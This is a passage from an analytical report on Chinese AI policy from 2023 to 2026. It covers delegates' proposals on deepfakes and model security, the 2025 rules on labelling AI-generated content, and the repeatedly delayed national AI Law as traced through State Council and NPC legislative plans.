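- The agencies had released a draft in September 2024, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *China released new measures for labelling AI-generated and synthetic content* (2025).
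- The accompanying technical standard, Standardization Administration of China's *网络安全技术 人工智能生成合成内容标识方法* (2025), bears the date February 28, before the sessions opened.
- The agencies signed the rules themselves, Cyberspace Administration of China's *Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025), on March 7, while the delegates were still meeting.

Lei wrote that public consultation on the draft had finished. In a statement reposted by zgm.cn (2025), the Cyberspace Administration said it was responding to broad public calls for legislation, stronger technical supervision and more responsibility for platforms, but it named no delegate. Those calls may have included submissions from earlier years, but the March 2025 proposals came too late to have started the process.

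The rules gave Li Dongsheng much of what he had asked for. They made labels compulsory, came with a technical standard, and gave companies almost six months to prepare. But Li had also wanted specific penalties for missing labels, and the rules leave punishment to existing laws and regulations. The rules also rank below a statute, so they did not resolve Lei's main complaint.

### Model security and the larger risks

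Deepfakes drew the most attention in 2025, but the cybersecurity executives were still worried about attacks. Qi Xiangdong told Fu that many companies and individuals had installed DeepSeek's model on their own servers and that nearly 90 percent of those servers had no security measures. Qi's company had also found a serious flaw in DeepSeek that exposed private data, and DeepSeek quickly fixed it. Qi warned that insiders could tamper with a model or corrupt its training data. He said that as models spread into factories and city systems, a successful attack on a model could stop production or cut off services.

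*AI advance prompting security safeguards* (Ouyang, 2025) reports that Qi now asked for mandatory security requirements for large models, and again for a special fund. Qi An Xin would profit from both, since companies would have to buy protection and the state would help pay to develop it. That is a reason to check the 90 percent figure, for which Fu gives no source beyond Qi, though the risk could still be real.

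Xiao Xinguang, a CPPCC member and founder of the security company Antiy, told Zhang Xinyi (2025) of China Electronics News that a new technology can speed up old threats, become a target and create new dangers. Xiao said large models also help defenders, for example by recognizing deepfakes. Zhang Yi, a lawyer and CPPCC member, said hacked AI systems could endanger public order and national security, and wanted a security framework to be a priority (China Daily, *Guardrails needed for AI growth*, 2025).

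Zhou Hongyi, who had asked for standards and evaluations in 2024, now emphasized lighter regulation. He told the Shine reporter that the authorities could not shut a model down for every mistake, and that companies should be able to correct themselves. He also praised DeepSeek's open-source strategy. Just Security's *Open Questions for China's Open-Source AI Regulation* attributes that praise to an NPC representative, but Zhou belongs to the CPPCC. He still listed security problems in DeepSeek, from the underlying model to the data users connect to it. Fu's account of these problems does not include the loss of human control.

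Zhou's 2024 category of "human security" comes closest to a proposal on catastrophic risk in the three years' coverage. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #12*, a newsletter that follows the subject closely, found that many of the 2024 proposals were about development and that several treated security as a matter of information or computer systems. It does not mention Zhou's category. For 2025, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) reviewed the official reports and listed no delegates' proposals on safety. A less famous delegate could have written about AI-designed pathogens or loss of control without being reported, so the lack of coverage is weak evidence that nobody did.

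Readers may confuse two people named Zeng Yi. One, a CPPCC member and the head of China Electronics Corporation, told the South China Morning Post in 2024 that "we are all very anxious", referring to China falling behind. The other, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, has publicly warned about the risks of the most advanced AI.

Delegates who wanted to raise severe risks from AI could have cited the country's leadership in support. At a press conference during the 2024 sessions, Foreign Minister Wang Yi called for human control of AI. In February 2025, days before the next sessions, Xi Jinping discussed AI safety with the Politburo as part of public security, and a revised national emergency plan listed AI among the risks to monitor.

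In 2023 delegates mainly saw AGI as something China should have, rather than as a danger. Their ambitions turned to industrial uses in 2024, and press coverage of AI's harms turned to deepfakes in 2025, after celebrities had become victims. Hackers were a concern in all three years, largely because Qi Xiangdong raised the issue each time. Calls for a national model also continued, including a new one in Huanqiu (2025) for a world-leading "sovereign-level" model. Zhu Songchun, who had compared AGI to the atomic bomb, planned a proposal in 2025 on support for young AI specialists. He said universities had rushed to open AI institutes and were struggling to find deans and teachers for them.

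## The proposed AI Law in delegates' bills and legislative plans

Lei Jun asked for a statute on one misuse of AI, while other delegates wanted a single law for the whole field. In June 2023 the State Council announced that it was preparing such a law. Its annual legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 listed a draft AI Law by name, each time in the lower of the plan's two ranks. The NPC Standing Committee never named an AI Law in its own plans. From September 2023 its plans referred to the "healthy development" of AI, which could mean one statute or several. No draft came up for review from 2023 to 2025, and China still had no national AI statute in November 2026.

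### The bills and the committee's replies

In March 2023, a group of delegates led by Fang Lan submitted a bill for an AI Law, citing urgent problems of safety, ethics and privacy. They wanted the law to protect human rights, regulate AI ethics, set up an oversight system, and promote international cooperation and common standards, according to Changhao Wei's summary.

The NPC's Education, Science, Culture and Public Health Committee responded to the bill at the end of the year. It said State Council agencies were doing preliminary research, particularly into privacy and tort liability (who must pay when an AI system causes harm). The committee promised to press the agencies to study the bill's proposals and speed up drafting, so that an AI Law could enter an annual plan "when the conditions are ripe". The reply was much more favorable than the one delegates later received about a Chips Law.

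Fang Yan, not Fang Lan, led the sponsors of the 2024 bill, which had a different emphasis. It asked for an AI Law that would strengthen the protection of state secrets and prevent espionage carried out with AI. In its reply, which Changhao Wei also summarizes, the committee said that the Ministry of Science and Technology was leading the work and had written a "framework draft", the most specific news of the period. Wei reports nothing about the draft's contents. The term suggests an outline, but in a year the work had moved from preliminary research to some kind of text.

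Delegates raised the AI Law again in 2025. Changhao Wei's *Updates on NPC Delegates' 2025 Legislative Proposals* lists it among the recurring requests on which the committees had "no meaningful updates".

It is hard to say how much the bills contributed. Global Times noted that the State Council's AI development plan had called for an initial system of AI laws, regulations and ethics in 2017, before any of the bills. The cabinet announced its draft three months after Fang Lan's bill, which is little time for a request from delegates to reach a ministry and change its plans. The bills are most clearly useful to outsiders because they obliged the committee to report on the ministries' progress.

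### What each plan says

| Date | Plan | Wording on AI |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Standing Committee, annual | No AI Law among the new laws listed as backup projects |
| June 2023 | State Council, annual | "Draft AI Law", among 34 bills it was preparing to submit |
| September 2023 | Standing Committee, five-year | No AI Law among 130 projects; "healthy development" of AI in an open clause after Category I |
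| May 2024 | Standing Committee, annual | Research on legislation for AI's "healthy development", alongside 23 named backup projects |
| May 2024 | State Council, annual | Draft AI Law, again among the bills it was preparing to submit |
| April 2025 | Standing Committee, annual | AI's healthy development among the backup projects, for research and drafting; review "depending on circumstances" |
| May 2025 | State Council, annual | No AI Law in the project list; the main text says to "advance legislative work" on AI's healthy development |
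| May 2026 | Standing Committee, annual | Still a backup item, with the same instructions as in 2025 |
| May 2026 | State Council, annual | "Accelerate" comprehensive legislation on AI's healthy development |

Several news outlets misread the June 2023 plan. Global Times reported that a draft would go to the Standing Committee for review that year. Feng (2023) wrote in the South China Morning Post article *China to draw up AI regulation in 2023* that the cabinet planned to submit a draft, and counted it among over 50 measures awaiting review. The State Council's project list contains 17 bills to submit and 34 to prepare, so the figure of over 50 probably comes from adding the two groups. The AI Law was among the 34 bills to prepare, for which the list names no drafting bodies, though it names one for each of the 17 to submit.

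Readers could have checked this at the time. The State Council (2023) published an English summary that mentioned only the 17 bills, not AI. Caixin's *China Puts Drafting AI Law on National Legislative Agenda* (2023) described the cabinet as "preparing" a draft and called the timeline unclear. The Standing Committee had published its own agenda a week earlier, and NPC Observer's list of the ten new laws among its backup projects does not include one on AI.

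The five-year plan of September 2023 is harder to interpret. After Category I, an open clause allows for unlisted laws on the Party leadership's priorities. Its examples include scientific innovation and "the healthy development of artificial intelligence", in NPC Observer's translation, and bills under it are to be reviewed "at the appropriate time". The clause puts AI near the highest category, but it does not guarantee a law, name a drafter or set a deadline within the term. The committee that answered Fang Yan's bill described AI legislation as a research project in the five-year plan, which sounds like Category III. The published plan lists data ownership and internet governance in that category, but not AI.

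A law covered only by the open clause can still pass, as China's law on Antarctic activities did in November 2026, after being a backup project in 2025. The five-year plan does not name that law either, but the NPC's environment committee treated it as covered by the same clause's promise to improve laws on foreign affairs. However, the committee had finished a draft before the current NPC first met in March 2023, while the science ministry had only its framework draft of an AI Law at the end of 2024.

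Zhao's Standing Committee work report of March 2024 names dozens of laws to write or revise but does not mention AI. Two months later, the annual legislative plan called for research on the subject, according to NPC Observer (2024). In its March 2025 work report, the Standing Committee promised to "intensify research" on legislation for emerging sectors, Changhao Wei reported. It listed AI first, followed by the digital economy, big data, autonomous driving, the low-altitude economy and aerospace.

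In May 2025, the State Council dropped the draft AI Law from its project list. For the previous two years, the cabinet had named it as a draft that it was preparing to submit. Trivium China's *Still no timeline for an AI Law* (2025) correctly says that the law "did not advance on the priority ladder", but does not mention its removal. The 2025 list names 16 bills to submit and 25 to prepare, and none is an AI Law. The plan mentions AI only in its main text, in one sentence at the end of a paragraph on science, education and culture. There, the cabinet tells departments to advance legislative work on AI's healthy development, without naming a law or a drafter. It dealt with overseas investment in the same way.

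This looks like a small demotion, because the cabinet's plan no longer lists the project by name, but it does not show that the government had abandoned the law. The new wording matches the phrase the Standing Committee had used since 2023, so the drafters may simply have aligned the two bodies' plans. The cabinet also marked the published text as abridged, so a project's absence from it is slightly weaker evidence that the full plan omitted it.

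### The scholars' drafts

Two complete drafts of an AI law, both written by scholars rather than the government, circulated in English during these years. A research group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published a model law in August 2023, which DigiChina's *Translation* (2023) labels an "unofficial scholars' draft". Another group of legal scholars, including Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law, published the second in March 2024. The drafts show what some Chinese experts wanted and are separate from the science ministry's framework draft.

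### Explanations for the delay

The plans don't explain the slow progress, and neither do the committee's replies as Changhao Wei summarizes them. The fullest explanation comes from two legal scholars, Zhi Zhenfeng of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and Dai Xin, a deputy dean of Peking University's law school. Legal Daily, a newspaper for the legal profession, interviewed them in July 2026 for *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* (roughly, "Give priority to encouraging innovation and supporting development"). China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026) combines their answers in English without saying who gave which.

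Zhi first argues, in the full interview, that the right time for a general law depends on how well lawmakers understand how AI develops, how industries use it, and how the existing rules work in practice. Without that knowledge, they cannot decide what to regulate or how strictly. The argument is reasonable, but Zhi gives no test for when lawmakers will know enough, and continued changes in the technology could delay the law indefinitely. Chinese regulators have also written binding rules on AI despite the same uncertainty, which they could do partly because departmental rules are easier to replace than a statute.

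The second explanation is that officials do not want to burden an industry they are trying to build. There is plenty of evidence that this concern exists. Zhi wants any legislation to put innovation first, tolerate honest mistakes and include "sandboxes" where companies can test products under lighter rules. Dai wants lawmakers to set firm safety limits and allow experiments within them. Xu Anbiao, a member of the Standing Committee, told Global Times (2026) that AI legislation was a worldwide problem and that lawmakers had to balance regulating AI with protecting its development.

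None of them says that concern for industry has delayed the draft. A general law might even help companies. Zhi lists gaps in the current rules that hold the industry back, including unclear data rights, unsettled intellectual property questions, and doubt about whether the developer, the provider or the user is liable for harm. A statute could settle all three. Concern for industry therefore better explains why officials would be careful about the law's contents than why they would go without a law.

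The third explanation, reliance on narrower rules, has the most support. Zhi describes it as a deliberate strategy of regulating particular uses of AI first and writing a unified law once conditions are right. Zhi argues that industries differ so much that a general law written too early would contain little beyond vague principles, and that court cases and local legislation can provide experience for writing a better one. Dai adds that regulators already had tools from years of supervising social media, online games and e-commerce.

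The government's conduct fits this account. Its rules on generative AI took effect on August 15, 2023, ten weeks after the cabinet announced the draft law, as DigiChina's *Forum* (2023) notes. The labelling rules followed in 2025. The approach now extends to statutes. In August 2026 the Standing Committee reviewed a revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law with a separate chapter on autonomous vehicles, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). Regulators have given this reason openly for another new industry. When delegates asked in 2025 for a law to promote the low-altitude economy, the agencies replied that the industry was still in transition and that they would first use other forms of legislation, including lower-level regulations, where the need was urgent.

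Zhi accepts that narrower rules have less authority and are harder to enforce, and so wants the requirements on algorithm registration, transparency and security assessment to move from departmental rules to a higher level of law. Lei Jun made much the same complaint about the rules on deepfakes.

The delay may also be less unusual than it looks. The five-year plan lists a related law, the Digital Economy Promotion Law, by name in Category II, which gives it a firmer position than the AI Law. An NPC committee formed a drafting team with 18 other agencies and started work in May 2024, but the law appears in neither of the Standing Committee's next two annual plans. Laws that involve many ministries tend to take years, and an AI Law would involve at least as many as this one.

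### From the Cybersecurity Law to the plans of 2026

AI did enter a national statute in October 2025, when the Standing Committee added an article on it to the Cybersecurity Law. In general terms, the article commits the state to supporting AI research, training data and computing power, and to improving ethical rules, monitoring risks and strengthening security supervision. Zhi calls it a solid legal basis for trustworthy, reliable and controllable AI. But the article leaves most of the proposals in Fang Lan's bill unresolved and does not settle who is liable for harm.

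Officials talked about a broader AI law more often in 2026. On March 9, the Standing Committee told the annual session that it would strengthen research on AI legislation, according to CGTN (2026), the international arm of China's state television. Xinhua's *Minister* (2026) reported that Justice Minister He Rong promised three days later to speed up this research, to encourage innovation through a better legal framework.

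Both annual plans came out on May 11. The State Council now wanted to accelerate "comprehensive" legislation on AI's healthy development. It also asked for faster work on narrower rules for data, computing power, algorithms, property rights, cybersecurity, supply chains and the main uses of AI, according to MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026). Wu Zeng, a vice-minister of justice, repeated the promise of comprehensive legislation on May 27, according to China's state television.

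The word "comprehensive" matters more than "accelerate" because it rules out a series of small measures, which "healthy development" in the plans of 2023 to 2025 could have meant. "Accelerate" is less informative because the committee had already promised, in its replies to the bills of 2023 and 2024, to press for faster drafting.

The NPC Standing Committee's own plan did not change to match the cabinet's. The *全国人大常委会2026年度立法工作计划* (2026) still lists AI's healthy development among the backup projects, with the same instruction to press on with research and drafting and again no date. Of the 22 laws that the 2025 plan named as backup projects, 11 had advanced to a first review or beyond by 2026, including revisions of the Teachers Law and the Water Law. The Standing Committee also reviewed an amendment to the Lawyers Law in August 2026, although that year's plan still listed it as a backup.

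On July 31, the National Development and Reform Commission said it would speed up the legislative process for an "AI Law", according to the technology site IT Home. That name had dropped out of the cabinet's list a year earlier. After another commission press conference on November 3, Caixin reported that China would accelerate "foundational" and comprehensive AI legislation. Neither report gives a date for a draft.

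Three days after that press conference, the Standing Committee closed a session at which it passed the Antarctic law and ratified an agreement to establish a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, according to People's Daily's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). The legislature had not yet received a draft of a national AI law. Laws usually take about ten months from first review to passage, so a draft would need to arrive by about spring 2027 for the current NPC to pass it before its term ends in March 2028.
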